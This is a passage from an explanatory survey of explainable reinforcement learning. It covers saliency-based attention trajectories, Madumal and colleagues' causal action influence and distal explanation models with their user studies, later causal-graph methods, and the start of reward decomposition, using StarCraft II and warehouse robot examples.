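Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) carry out this kind of investigation quantitatively in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over a fixed set of screens, and track each object's share throughout training. They then test the result against the agent's behaviour. "Attention" here means a share of saliency, and the agents need no attention layer.

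In Breakout, agents trained by two methods based on Q-values ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained by two methods that learn a policy directly. Recolouring the bricks removed almost all of the first group's reward at some stages of training and hardly affected the second group's. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which none of the agents attended to much, made no measurable difference. This is a much stronger result than a single map, because the attention figures revealed a weakness that didn't show in the game scores.

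The researchers also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Agents continued to give it some attention, and in a test that let them play only one of the two balls at a time, they still sometimes chose the unrewarded one.

A third experiment was less conclusive. A simulated arm learned to press coloured buttons, relying more on its sense of joint position than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons did look at them more, but they scored far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would be a more direct test.

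The method requires someone to list the objects in advance, and it can easily miss relations such as the distance between two objects or the speed of a ball.

### What a perfect attribution would leave out

Suppose all these problems were solved, and a perfect attribution showed that the warehouse robot went to the dock because of its low battery reading. This would still not answer a user who asked, "Why the dock and not the small parcel?"

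The attribution would not reveal the robot's goal. The robot learned to go to the dock because charging leads to a large delivery. A second robot could take the same action in every state but have learned to dock because its designer rewarded it for parking there. Any method that calculates its scores from the policy must give both robots the same scores, because their policies are identical.

Scoring inputs by their effect on the Q-value rather than on the action takes future rewards into account, but only as a total. The attribution divides the robot's Q-value of 2.6 for docking among the sensor readings, but the user needs to see how much each possible outcome contributes to it.

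An attribution compares what the robot does with what it would do if it lacked some information, but the user wants to compare two actions given the same information. Scoring the gap between the two Q-values, which is 0.6 in favour of the dock, comes closer to that. Because Shapley values add, each reading's score for the gap is its score for docking minus its score for carrying. Anything that raises both Q-values equally cancels out, which solves the problem that Huber and colleagues identified. These scores might show that the low battery favours the dock, but not what the robot would gain by charging.

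Finally, a saliency map describes one moment, and the reason for docking lies at least one step later. A video of these maps shows which pixels matter at each moment but doesn't connect an early action to a later reward. Greydanus and colleagues tried to look beyond the current frame by slightly weakening an agent's memory. In Pong and Breakout, this change affected the agent's choice most just before the ball hit the paddle, but they noted that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance then.

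To answer the user's question, a method needs to represent what each action leads to.

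## How do Madumal's causal models answer "why" and "why not"?

A causal graph can represent what an action leads to. For the warehouse robot with the nearly flat battery, one arrow might run from docking to a charged battery, and another from a charged battery to a large delivery. A program can follow these arrows to answer "Why did the robot dock?" with "Because docking charges the battery, which leads to a large delivery."

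In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) developed a method that uses causal models to explain the behaviour of model-free agents. They started from a theory in cognitive science that people understand events through mental models of cause and effect. They focused on "Why action A?" and "Why not action A?" because an earlier study had found that users of intelligent systems most want answers to these questions.

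### Structural causal models

The method extends the structural causal model, which Halpern and Pearl describe in *Causes and Explanations*. Such a model has two kinds of variable. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, and equations inside the model determine the endogenous ones. Formally, the model has four parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{F} \rangle$$

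$\mathcal{U}$ is the set of exogenous variables, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of endogenous variables, and $\mathcal{R}$ lists the values each variable can take. $\mathcal{F}$ contains one structural equation $F_X$ for each endogenous variable $X$, which computes the value of $X$ from other variables.

In Halpern and Pearl's forest fire example, the exogenous variables cover background conditions, such as whether the wood is dry and whether there is oxygen. If those conditions allow a fire, the equation for "fire" gives 1 when lightning strikes or an arsonist lights a match, and 0 otherwise.

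An ordinary statistical model could also predict fires from lightning and matches, but the equations of a causal model are meant to hold even when someone intervenes. To find out what would have happened without the arsonist, an analyst sets "match" to 0, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates. If lightning struck too, the forest still burns. Setting "fire" to 0 does not change the lightning, because the equation for a cause does not contain its effect.

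The model forms a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. Madumal and colleagues don't allow loops in this graph, so no variable can cause itself, even indirectly.

### Tying each arrow to an action

A causal model of an agent's surroundings can leave out the agent's actions. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. In the model's equation, whether the user has coffee depends on whether the robot has coffee and where the robot is. The equation includes no action, although the robot must hand over the cup before the user has coffee.

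An action influence model adds a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ to a structural causal model and ties each equation to one action. The equation $F_{X.A}$ gives the effect on variable $X$ of taking action $A$, and a variable that several actions can change has a separate equation for each. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, describe the result as a collection of structural causal models, one per action.

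Madumal and colleagues' main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each side builds a base and an army and tries to destroy the other's. The agent has four actions, and its graph has nine state variables:

| Action | What it changes | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | Number of supply depots | Number of workers |
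| Build barracks | Number of barracks | Number of workers |
| Train offensive unit | Number of the agent's units | Number of supply depots and barracks |
| Attack | Enemy units destroyed, enemy buildings destroyed | Number, health and location of the agent's units, and location of the enemy |

Four actions and nine variables could require 36 equations, but this graph needs only five because most actions don't affect most variables. The two variables that count things destroyed have no outgoing arrows. Madumal and colleagues call such variables reward variables and treat them as the agent's goals.

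### Fitting the equations

The method has three phases. A person draws the graph, a program fits the equations while the agent learns, and the program then generates explanations from the graph.

For the second phase, the program stores a record of every step the agent takes:

$$e_t = (s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$$

Each record contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The program uses regression to fit the equations to random batches of these records. Each record updates only the equations for the action it contains. For example, if the agent built a supply depot, the record updates only $F_{S.A_s}(W)$, which predicts the number of supply depots $S$ from the number of workers $W$ when the agent takes the action $A_s$.

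Suppose that after building a depot the agent had 1 depot when it had 4 workers, 2 when it had 8, and 4 when it had 16. These numbers are invented, but they show what the regression learns. The best straight line through them is

$$F_{S.A_s}(W) = W/4$$

which gives 3 depots for 12 workers. The number of depots the agent already has is not an input, because a structural equation calculates a variable only from other variables. So the equation does not represent the fact that building a depot adds one. It gives the number of depots that the agent has typically had, just after building one, with that many workers.

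Madumal and colleagues call such values "optimal". The name is accurate if the agent was playing well when it produced the records, but the program collects them during training, when the agent is still making mistakes.

Madumal and colleagues do not claim to learn an accurate model of the game. A model-based agent needs an accurate model to plan, but an explanation may need only a rough approximation. They also argue that it is much easier for a person to say which variables affect which than to write the equations, and that data can be used to test the person's choices.

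### Answering "why?"

To explain an action, the program starts at the variable that the action changes directly, called the head, and follows the arrows to the reward variables. A complete explanation consists of the head, the reward variables and every variable in between, each with its current value.

If the user asks why the agent built a supply depot, the head is the number of depots. The arrows lead from there to the number of the agent's units, and then to the number of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The explanation is that the agent built a depot to have more depots, which lets it have a larger army, which lets it destroy more of the enemy.

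In a large graph, the chain could be long enough to overwhelm the user. A minimally complete explanation therefore keeps only the head, the reward variables and the variables immediately before the reward variables. The supply depot explanation stays the same because its chain has no other variables. A warehouse robot might have a longer chain, from a charged battery to a large parcel on board, then to the parcel's arrival at the loading bay, then to a delivery. The minimally complete explanation would leave out the parcel on board.

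Madumal and colleagues base the choice of what to keep partly on psychology. They cite experiments by McClure and Hilton as evidence that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action. Because a reward is only a number, they also include the variables that lead directly to it. They include the head because a distant goal doesn't show what the action achieves immediately. They acknowledge that this rule is simple and that a better one might account for what the user already knows.

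"Minimally complete" describes the length of the explanation. It does not mean that the facts left in the explanation guarantee the agent's decision, as a sufficient reason would. With one depot and 22 units, as in the example below, the agent could still act differently if another variable were different.

### Answering "why not?"

An answer to "Why this and not that?" should mention only what differs between the two cases. Philosophers call this the difference condition. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, restated it for structural causal models and gave the example of a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. If a user asks why the program chose "bee" and not "fly", a good answer is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The answer should leave out the animal's six legs, because a fly has six too.

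Madumal and colleagues apply the same idea to actions. The program takes the minimally complete explanation for the action the agent chose, using the current values of the variables. It then builds a counterfactual state for the action the user suggested. Variables before that action in the graph keep their current values, and the structural equations provide new values for the variables after it. The program uses this state to produce a minimally complete explanation for the suggested action. It then reports the variables whose values differ between the two explanations, along with the reward variables of the action the agent chose.

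The printed formula for the last step has a mistake. It requires the two sets of values to overlap, but the accompanying text says the explanation should include only differences, and Miller's condition requires them not to overlap.

The paper's worked example has a more serious problem. The agent has built a supply depot, and a user asks why it did not build barracks. Madumal and colleagues give these values for the two states:

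| State | Workers | Supply depots | Barracks | Agent's units | Enemy units destroyed | Enemy buildings destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Counterfactual | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

The only difference is that the agent has 1 supply depot in the actual state and 3 in the counterfactual one. A sentence template turns this into an answer: building a supply depot is more desirable because it leads to more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

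But the counterfactual state is supposed to show what would follow from building barracks. According to the definition, the equations should recalculate the number of barracks, then the number of units, then the numbers of units and buildings destroyed. The number of supply depots is not on that path, so it should stay the same, yet it is the only value that changes.

The 3 may come from the equation for the action the agent did take. Madumal and colleagues note that this explanation requires the optimal number of supply depots, which an equation like the invented one above would calculate from the number of workers. If so, the program has compared the number of depots the agent has with the number it should have. That gives a sensible reason for building a depot but doesn't compare it with building barracks. The answer doesn't mention barracks, and it would work equally well if the user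 had asked, "Why not attack?"

This looks like a slip in the example rather than a flaw in the approach, because two related papers contrast the expected variable. In the first version of the paper, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), the agent trains soldiers and the user again asks why it did not build barracks. The answer begins with the fact that the agent has two barracks, which is the optimal number. *Distal Explanations* also contrasts the number of barracks when a user asks about building them. A similar answer for the 2020 example might be that the agent already has enough barracks but is two depots short.

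Even with that correction, the comparison is uneven because the values for the chosen action describe the present, while those for the rejected action come from a simulation of what would happen next. A user who wants to know which action leads to a better result needs simulations of both, as in van der Waa and colleagues' method.

### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues reasoned that a model is useful for explanation only if it can predict what the agent will do. They therefore tested their model's predictions in StarCraft II and in five standard problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft.

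The equations describe the environment and not the agent's policy, so the program needs a further rule to turn them into a prediction. It puts the current state into every equation and measures how far each result is from the present value of that variable:

$$\left|\,X_{\text{now}} - F_{X.A}(\text{current state})\,\right|$$

The program then predicts the action whose equation has the largest gap. Suppose the StarCraft II agent has 1 depot and the equation for depots gives 3, a gap of 2. The agent also has 2 barracks and the equation for barracks gives 2.5, a gap of 0.5. If the gaps for the other actions are also below 2, the program predicts that the agent will build a depot. The rule is based on the assumption that a good agent will correct whatever is furthest from its optimal value.

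Madumal and colleagues present the rule as an approximation. It could fail because an agent might ignore a large gap in an unimportant variable. The printed rule also compares the gaps directly, so a variable that runs into the hundreds could outweigh one that rarely exceeds five, unless someone rescales them first.

They fitted the equations in three ways and obtained these accuracies:

| Task | State variables | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
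|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

Neural networks offered little advantage over linear regression and took longer to fit. In StarCraft II, linear regression took 0.144 seconds and a neural network took 3.33 seconds.

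Madumal and colleagues attribute the high score in StarCraft II to the game's clear causal structure. The score in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, is low because the robot's actions are continuous. Each can take any value within a range, but an action influence model needs a separate equation for each action on a finite list.

The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A score of 94.7% is far better than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four actions. But some agents repeat one action for most of a game, and always predicting that action would also score well. Madumal and colleagues do not report how often each agent took its most common action.

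### The study with 120 people

The more important test was whether the explanations helped people. Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and split them into four groups of 30. On average, participants rated their own StarCraft II experience 2.02 out of 5.

After learning to recognise the agent's actions, all participants watched five 15-second clips from a 22-minute recording of the agent playing against the game's built-in opponent. The three groups given explanations could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions about each clip as they liked. One group received causal explanations together with the relevant part of the graph. A second received a more detailed version that broke each action into smaller steps. For example, building barracks became selecting a worker, a building type and a position.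 A third received explanations based on one of Khan's templates, stating that an action is likely to increase some relevant variable. The fourth group received no explanations.

Participants then watched eight new 10-second clips and predicted the agent's next action. They could choose one of three actions or "I don't know". In four of the clips, the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain that had come up earlier, but with different values. In the other four, the behaviour was new, but participants could work it out by combining earlier chains.

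A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so the maximum was 16:

| Explanations | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who guessed among the three actions would average about 5.3, so people who received no explanations had evidently learned something by watching the agent. Guessing is a better baseline than answering "I don't know" every time, which would score 8 and makes the two lower averages look very poor, because participants hardly ever gave that answer. When Madumal and colleagues rescored it as 0, no group's average fell by more than 0.1, which implies about six such answers among 960 predictions.

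So few people answered "I don't know" that the scores convert easily into the number of correct predictions. The causal group got about 5.5 out of 8 right, and the group without explanations got about 4.2.

A test of all four groups together found significant differences between them, with a p-value of 0.003. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as these if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Comparing the groups in pairs gave these results:

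| Comparison | Difference in mean score | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and none | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
| Causal and relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal and none | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal and relevant variables | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |
| Causal and detailed causal | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
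| Relevant variables and none | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 |

This is good evidence that the causal explanations helped people predict the agent. The size of the benefit is much less certain. With 30 people in each group, the advantage over relevant variables could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 4 points. The detailed version, which was also based on a causal graph, was not significantly better than either alternative. Within the causal group, people who asked more questions did not score significantly higher. Participants did slightly worse on the clips with new behaviour.

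The study cannot show which part of the causal explanations helped. Those explanations included the agent's goals as well as the immediate effects of its actions, while the template included only a variable that the action was likely to increase. A template that added "and the goal is to destroy enemy units" might have helped just as much. Testing that would require a group that was told the goals but not the causal chain.

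### Satisfaction and trust

After each of the five explained clips, participants rated the explanations on a five-point scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They rated how far they agreed that the explanation was satisfying, had sufficient detail, seemed complete, and helped them understand how the system worked. The table shows how much higher the causal group's average ratings were than those of two other groups:

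| Statement | Compared with relevant variables | p-value | Compared with none | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.87 | 0.012 | 0.71 | 0.061 |
| Sufficient detail | 1.01 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.039 |
| Satisfying | 0.74 | 0.029 | 0.63 | 0.082 |
| Helped me understand | 0.40 | 0.316 | 0.33 | 0.497 |

The causal explanations were rated significantly higher than the relevant-variable explanations on every statement except the last, but significantly higher than no explanations only for sufficient detail. People given relevant-variable explanations gave slightly lower ratings on all four statements than people who only watched the clips.

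Somewhat surprisingly, the causal group was significantly better at predicting the agent but not significantly more likely to report understanding it, so the ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

Participants also rated whether they were confident in the agent and whether they found it predictable, reliable and safe. Madumal and colleagues had expected people who understood the agent better to trust it more. The causal group's ratings were high, but none of the differences between groups was significant. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with an agent before they trust it, or that this one was not a trustworthy StarCraft II player. If the agent was not trustworthy, a good explanation should not have raised trust.

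### What the method requires

The main weakness Madumal and colleagues identify is that someone must supply the graph. In the StarCraft II graph, for example, attacking has arrows to the enemy's losses but not to the number or health of the agent's own units. If a user asks why the agent did not attack, the explanation therefore cannot be that it would have lost too many soldiers, even if the agent learned exactly that from experience. Fitting the equations to more data would not help, because regression only adjusts the arrows already in the graph.

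A second limitation is that the StarCraft II model assumed linear relationships among just nine variables. A linear model cannot represent a threshold, such as the size an army must reach before it can break through the enemy's defences. Decision trees and neural networks can, and Madumal and colleagues tried both in the prediction test, but they used linear regression in the study of 120 people.

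Later researchers have removed some of these restrictions. Yu and colleagues' method learns the graph from data and can handle continuous actions. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, also learn the graph from data, but they argue that tying arrows to actions is unhelpful in games where a player controls many units at once. For example, viewers could see most of what an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base shows by watching the game. Their method instead looks for effects between broader features, such as the number of units of each type, but experts still have to choose those features.

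## What did the causal models leave out, and how were they extended?

Madumal and colleagues soon objected to their own method in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The equations in an action influence model describe how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it.

Suppose a StarCraft II agent builds a supply depot every two minutes, whatever the state of the game, because that worked well in training. If a user asked why it built one, the program would still follow the arrows from depots to a larger army and on to the enemy's losses. Those causal links are real in the game, but the size of the army played no part in the agent's decision. The equations partly reflect the agent's habits, because the program fits them to the agent's own games, but none of them takes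 a state and returns an action.

### How people explain an agent

The new method, the distal explanation model, grew out of a study of explanations that people wrote themselves. Thirty participants watched an agent play StarCraft II. A third received causal explanations, a third received explanations based on Khan's template, and a third received none. They then watched eight new clips. For each clip, they predicted the agent's next action and wrote an explanation of its behaviour, which produced 240 explanations in total.

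The researchers tagged the concepts in each explanation. The most common were the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of barracks. References to the future came third. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The older causal explanations named variables and goals but no later action.

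The study's design may have encouraged people to mention the future, because they wrote each explanation just after predicting what the agent would do next. Some of the published examples, such as "It will keep attacking while it has the advantage", read more like predictions than explanations.

### A tree, a graph and a forecast

The distal explanation model combines a decision tree, a causal graph and a recurrent neural network.

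The tree is a surrogate for the agent. The program records the state and action at every training step, and fits a tree that picks the same actions. It limits the tree to as many endpoints as there are actions (four in StarCraft II) to keep it readable. The tests on the way to an endpoint serve as the reasons for the action. In one example, the tree's explanation for building a supply depot is that the agent has 4 units and 1 barracks.

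The program then uses the causal graph to filter these reasons, keeping only the variables on the chain from the action to the goals. A new depot affects the size of the army but not the number of barracks, so the program drops the barracks. This leaves the explanation that the agent has 4 units and its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

To answer "why not?", the program changes the state until the tree picks the action the user asked about. In another example, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a depot, and the user asks why it did not build more barracks. The program lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just below the tree's threshold of 2, and the tree then picks building barracks. The answer contrasts 3 with 1.99. The older model instead changed the action and calculated what would follow. The new answer addresses the objection because it is about the agent's choice,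 but it no longer compares the consequences of the two actions.

This example also shows a flaw in the filter. The tree's choice of a depot depended on the number of barracks, but the filter would remove that number from the answer to "Why a depot?" because it is not on the depot's causal chain. Such variables, which Madumal and colleagues call causally irrelevant to the action, don't affect what the action does, but they do affect whether the agent takes it.

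The recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, uses the agent's recent states and actions to predict what Madumal and colleagues call the distal action. This is the later action that depends most on the present one. In practice, the network is trained to predict the next action in the same causal chain. It learns which action usually comes next, and the claim that the present action *enables* that action is based on the graph.

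Suppose the agent instead trains a marine, a type of soldier, and the user again asks why it did not build barracks. The older model's answer is that training a marine gives the agent more units, and the goal is to destroy the enemy's units and buildings. The distal answer adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training a marine enables it to attack. This is more informative, and a viewer can check it by watching for the attack. But neither answer mentions barracks, and the 18 does not match the accompanying text, which gives the actual number of units as 10 and the counterfactual number as 5. "Optimal" is also misleading, because the threshold only marks where the tree switches between actions.

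### Accuracy and the study with 90 people

The tree predicted the agents' actions better than the older equations did in all six test tasks. This table shows the best result from the older model's three kinds of equation, next to the small tree and a tree of unlimited size:

| Task | Older equations | Small tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
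| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |

It is unsurprising that the tree did at least as well as the older model, since the program trains the tree to predict actions, while the older model needed an extra rule to turn its equations into predictions. The more useful result is that the small tree is about as accurate as the unlimited one, so keeping the tree readable reduces accuracy very little here.

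Madumal and colleagues then tested the explanations on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the adversarial scenario, the agent fought an enemy. In the rescue scenario, it had to find a missing unit and fly it home. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant controlled separate parts of the map and had to build a series of structures together. Every participant saw all three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation. For each scenario, they answered four questions about what the agent would do next or, in the collaborative scenario, what they would do next themselves.

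| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% correct | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario. They were significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario (p < 0.001), and not in the adversarial (p = 0.297) or rescue (p = 0.095) scenarios.

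Causal explanations beat no explanation only in the adversarial scenario, with a p-value of 0.019. Even that evidence is weak, because the published statistics imply that the test treated all 120 answers in each group as independent, although each person provided four of them. A second test gave a p-value of 0.056.

The gain in the collaborative scenario is large, and Madumal and colleagues say more research is needed to explain it. One possible reason is that the task consists of doing things in the right order, so an explanation that names a later action nearly gives away the answer. The ratings followed the same pattern. In the collaborative scenario, 42% of ratings gave distal explanations top marks for helping people understand, compared with 19% for causal ones. In the rescue scenario, the two were about equal.

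The study does not show whether explaining the agent's choice rather than the environment helps, because distal explanations combined reasons from the tree with a forecast, and no group received only one of these.

### Is the tree any closer to the agent?

The tree answers the objection only if it picks actions for the same reasons as the agent, and matching the agent's actions does not guarantee that. Suppose the warehouse robot docks whenever its battery falls below 20%, which usually happens after three hours of work. A tree trained on its records could learn the rule "dock after three hours" and match almost every action. It would be wrong to explain that the robot docked because it had worked for three hours, but the error might go unnoticed until a bigger battery let the robot work longer before docking.

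In some tasks, the path through the tree sometimes leads to an action the agent did not take. In LunarLander this happens about 27% of the time. The tree also learns from records of the agent's training, so it partly imitates earlier versions of the policy.

High agreement is not always enough, either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched a network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models, and several did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. Those networks were not agents, but an imitating tree could fail in the same way if, for example, it matched 97% of an agent's moves and the other 3% included the moves that win games.

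Explanations based on the tree can still be wrong about the agent, even when they describe the tree correctly. The older explanations had much the same problem, since they could be true of the game but false of the agent. The tree is still some progress because it describes choices, and anyone can measure how often it gets them wrong.

A program can avoid the copy by testing the agent directly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches the states around the current one and checks what the agent would do in each. It returns the connected region of states in which the action stays the same, along with the smallest changes to the state that would change the action. For the warehouse robot, this would reveal the 20% threshold. The search is exact, but it requires discrete state variables, and the result does not include what the robot gains by docking.

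In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) instead build a causal model of the calculation that produces the policy. Its variables include the rewards, the probabilities of each next state and the values of future states, and its equations are the ones a planner solves to choose an action. Roughly, a variable is a cause of the action if changing it would change the action.

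For the warehouse robot with the nearly flat battery, the probability that the dock is free is a cause of the decision to dock, because the robot would carry the small parcel if the dock were free less often. The reward of 5 for the large parcel is also a cause, because a reward of 4 would reduce the value of docking to 1.88, below the 2 for carrying the small parcel. Changing the discount factor would change the decision too, but Nashed and colleagues treat it as a fixed background condition, so it never appears as a cause in their explanations.

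This approach can find different reasons for the same move. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid with four goals turns left. When it lost 1 point for repairs, the rewards at goals 1 and 3 both caused the turn. When it gained 2 points for repairs, only the reward at goal 3 did, because the robot would now keep returning to a repair station and never reach goal 1. The explanation helped to uncover a badly designed reward.

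In a study, 189 people ranked explanations of a simulated car's manoeuvres. They preferred these causal explanations to older ones based on the same kinds of information, but the study did not test whether the causal explanations helped them understand the car better.

For a planner that really calculates its policy this way, the method answers the objection. But a model-free agent has no such calculation to examine. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* that a deep reinforcement learning network does not explicitly represent the rewards or the transition probabilities, so no explanation method can read them from it.

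### Learning the graph from data

The distal model still needs a person to draw the causal graph, which Madumal and colleagues admit may be infeasible for larger problems. Yu and colleagues removed this requirement in 2023 with a causal world model, a program that learns to predict the next state and learns which variables affect which.

It draws an arrow from a present variable or action $u_i$ to a next-step variable $v_j$ only if $u_i$ helps to predict $v_j$ when all the other present variables and actions, $u_{-i}$, are already known:

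$$u_i \rightarrow v_j \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". In StarCraft II, for example, the number of supply depots tends to rise with the game time. But the time doesn't help predict the next number of depots once the present number and the agent's action are known, so the program draws no arrow from time to depots. The rule finds the right graph if the next-step variables are independent of one another given the present, and no effects cancel out.

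The program then trains a small neural network for each next-step variable to predict it from its causes. The agent's action determines how much weight each cause gets, and the program ignores causes with low weights when it explains that action. One model trained on all the data can therefore produce a separate graph for each action. This also works for continuous actions, where learning the graphs one by one would be impossible.

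To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps with the world model and the agent's policy, then traces the paths from the action to the rewards. In one StarCraft II task, the agent had to produce as many marines as possible in 15 minutes. The explanation for building supply depots was that this would raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after four steps. For a "why not?" question, the program simulates the action the user asked about over the same number of steps. This corrects the action influence model's uneven comparison of the present state with a simulated future.

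Yu and colleagues checked the method in an artificial environment with a known causal graph and many misleading correlations. It correctly identified 99.3% of the causal relationships, compared with 97.0% when a separate graph was learned for each action and 90.0% when the weights were used without the independence tests. In the marine task, leaving out the tests led to absurd explanations, such as that the number of depots rises to 4 because the game time is 140.

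Human players know that more workers bring in more money, but the learned graph for the marine task had no arrow from workers to money because the agent had built too few workers for the link to show in the data. The graph is wrong about the game, but it may be a better guide to this agent than a correct one. An expert would have drawn the arrow, and the program could then have explained that the agent built workers to earn money, even though the agent had little chance to learn that connection.

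Yu and colleagues also used the world model to generate simulated experience for training agents. These agents did almost as well as agents trained with ordinary world models, which use every variable to predict every other. The researchers argue that explanations are more faithful when they come from the same model that guided the agent's learning. That is reasonable, since whatever the model got right or wrong affected what the agent learned. But a separate network still picks the actions, and the explanation doesn't show how that network works. The argument also doesn't apply to their example of a continuous version of LunarLander, where they fitted the model to an agent that was already trained.

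The method still needs a person to choose the variables. For the marine task, the researchers picked 6 of the hundreds the game provides. They did not test the explanations on people.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Causal methods for explaining agents still work mostly at the level of the environment or the policy's behaviour, according to *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026). For example, a method in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a model of state changes alongside the policy, so the 2020 objection applies fully to it. The main evidence for the method's stability is that its importance scores varied 82% less than random scores, which is a very easy standard to meet.

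Zhang and colleagues replaced the independence tests, which become slow with many variables. For each pair of features, their program estimates how a change in one would affect the other with the remaining features held fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. With 14 features from a simple strategy game, the program took 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods.

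The resulting model predicted 86.0% of the agent's actions in that game, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary decision tree. In CartPole, the tree did better, predicting 94.1% to the model's 91.4%. In a small study, eight experienced players answered 8 of 8 prediction questions correctly with the causal graphs and 4 of 8 with Shapley scores and earlier game states. Zhang and colleagues state that the graphs are surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning.

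Other researchers have turned to explaining why agents fail. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) runs a world model backwards to generate an earlier state in which the agent would have chosen the action the user proposed. This suits people who cannot retrain the agent but can change its surroundings. In a user study, the method significantly improved participants' ability to identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail.

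Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, experiment on a trained agent by adding a small random change to each action before the agent carries it out, and recording the total reward. Their program uses many such runs to learn a model with just two variables: the total reward, and a single cause that summarises the states and actions that most affect that reward.

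The model showed that an agent trained to swing a pendulum upright did better when swinging clockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For a robot arm that plays table tennis, the model linked low rewards to swinging forward too early and to balls near the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with the finding about the edge. Because the researchers changed the agents' actions, these results are stronger causal evidence than a graph fitted to recorded games. They show which behaviour makes the policy succeed or fail, but not why the robot's network swings the arm too early.

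## How does splitting the reward show why one action was preferred?

A Q-value is a single number for the total reward an agent expects from an action. Reward decomposition splits that number by giving each type of reward its own Q-value. Unlike Madumal's graphs and trees, these are values the agent itself uses to choose an action.

For the warehouse robot with the nearly flat battery, the split might look like this:

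| Action | Cost of the trip | Small parcel | Large parcel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the dock | −1 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Carry the small parcel | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | −1 | −2 | +3.6 | +0.6 |

The bottom row shows why the robot prefers the dock to the small parcel. It loses 1 for the trip and 2 by giving up the small parcel, but the 3.6 it expects from the large parcel outweighs both losses combined.

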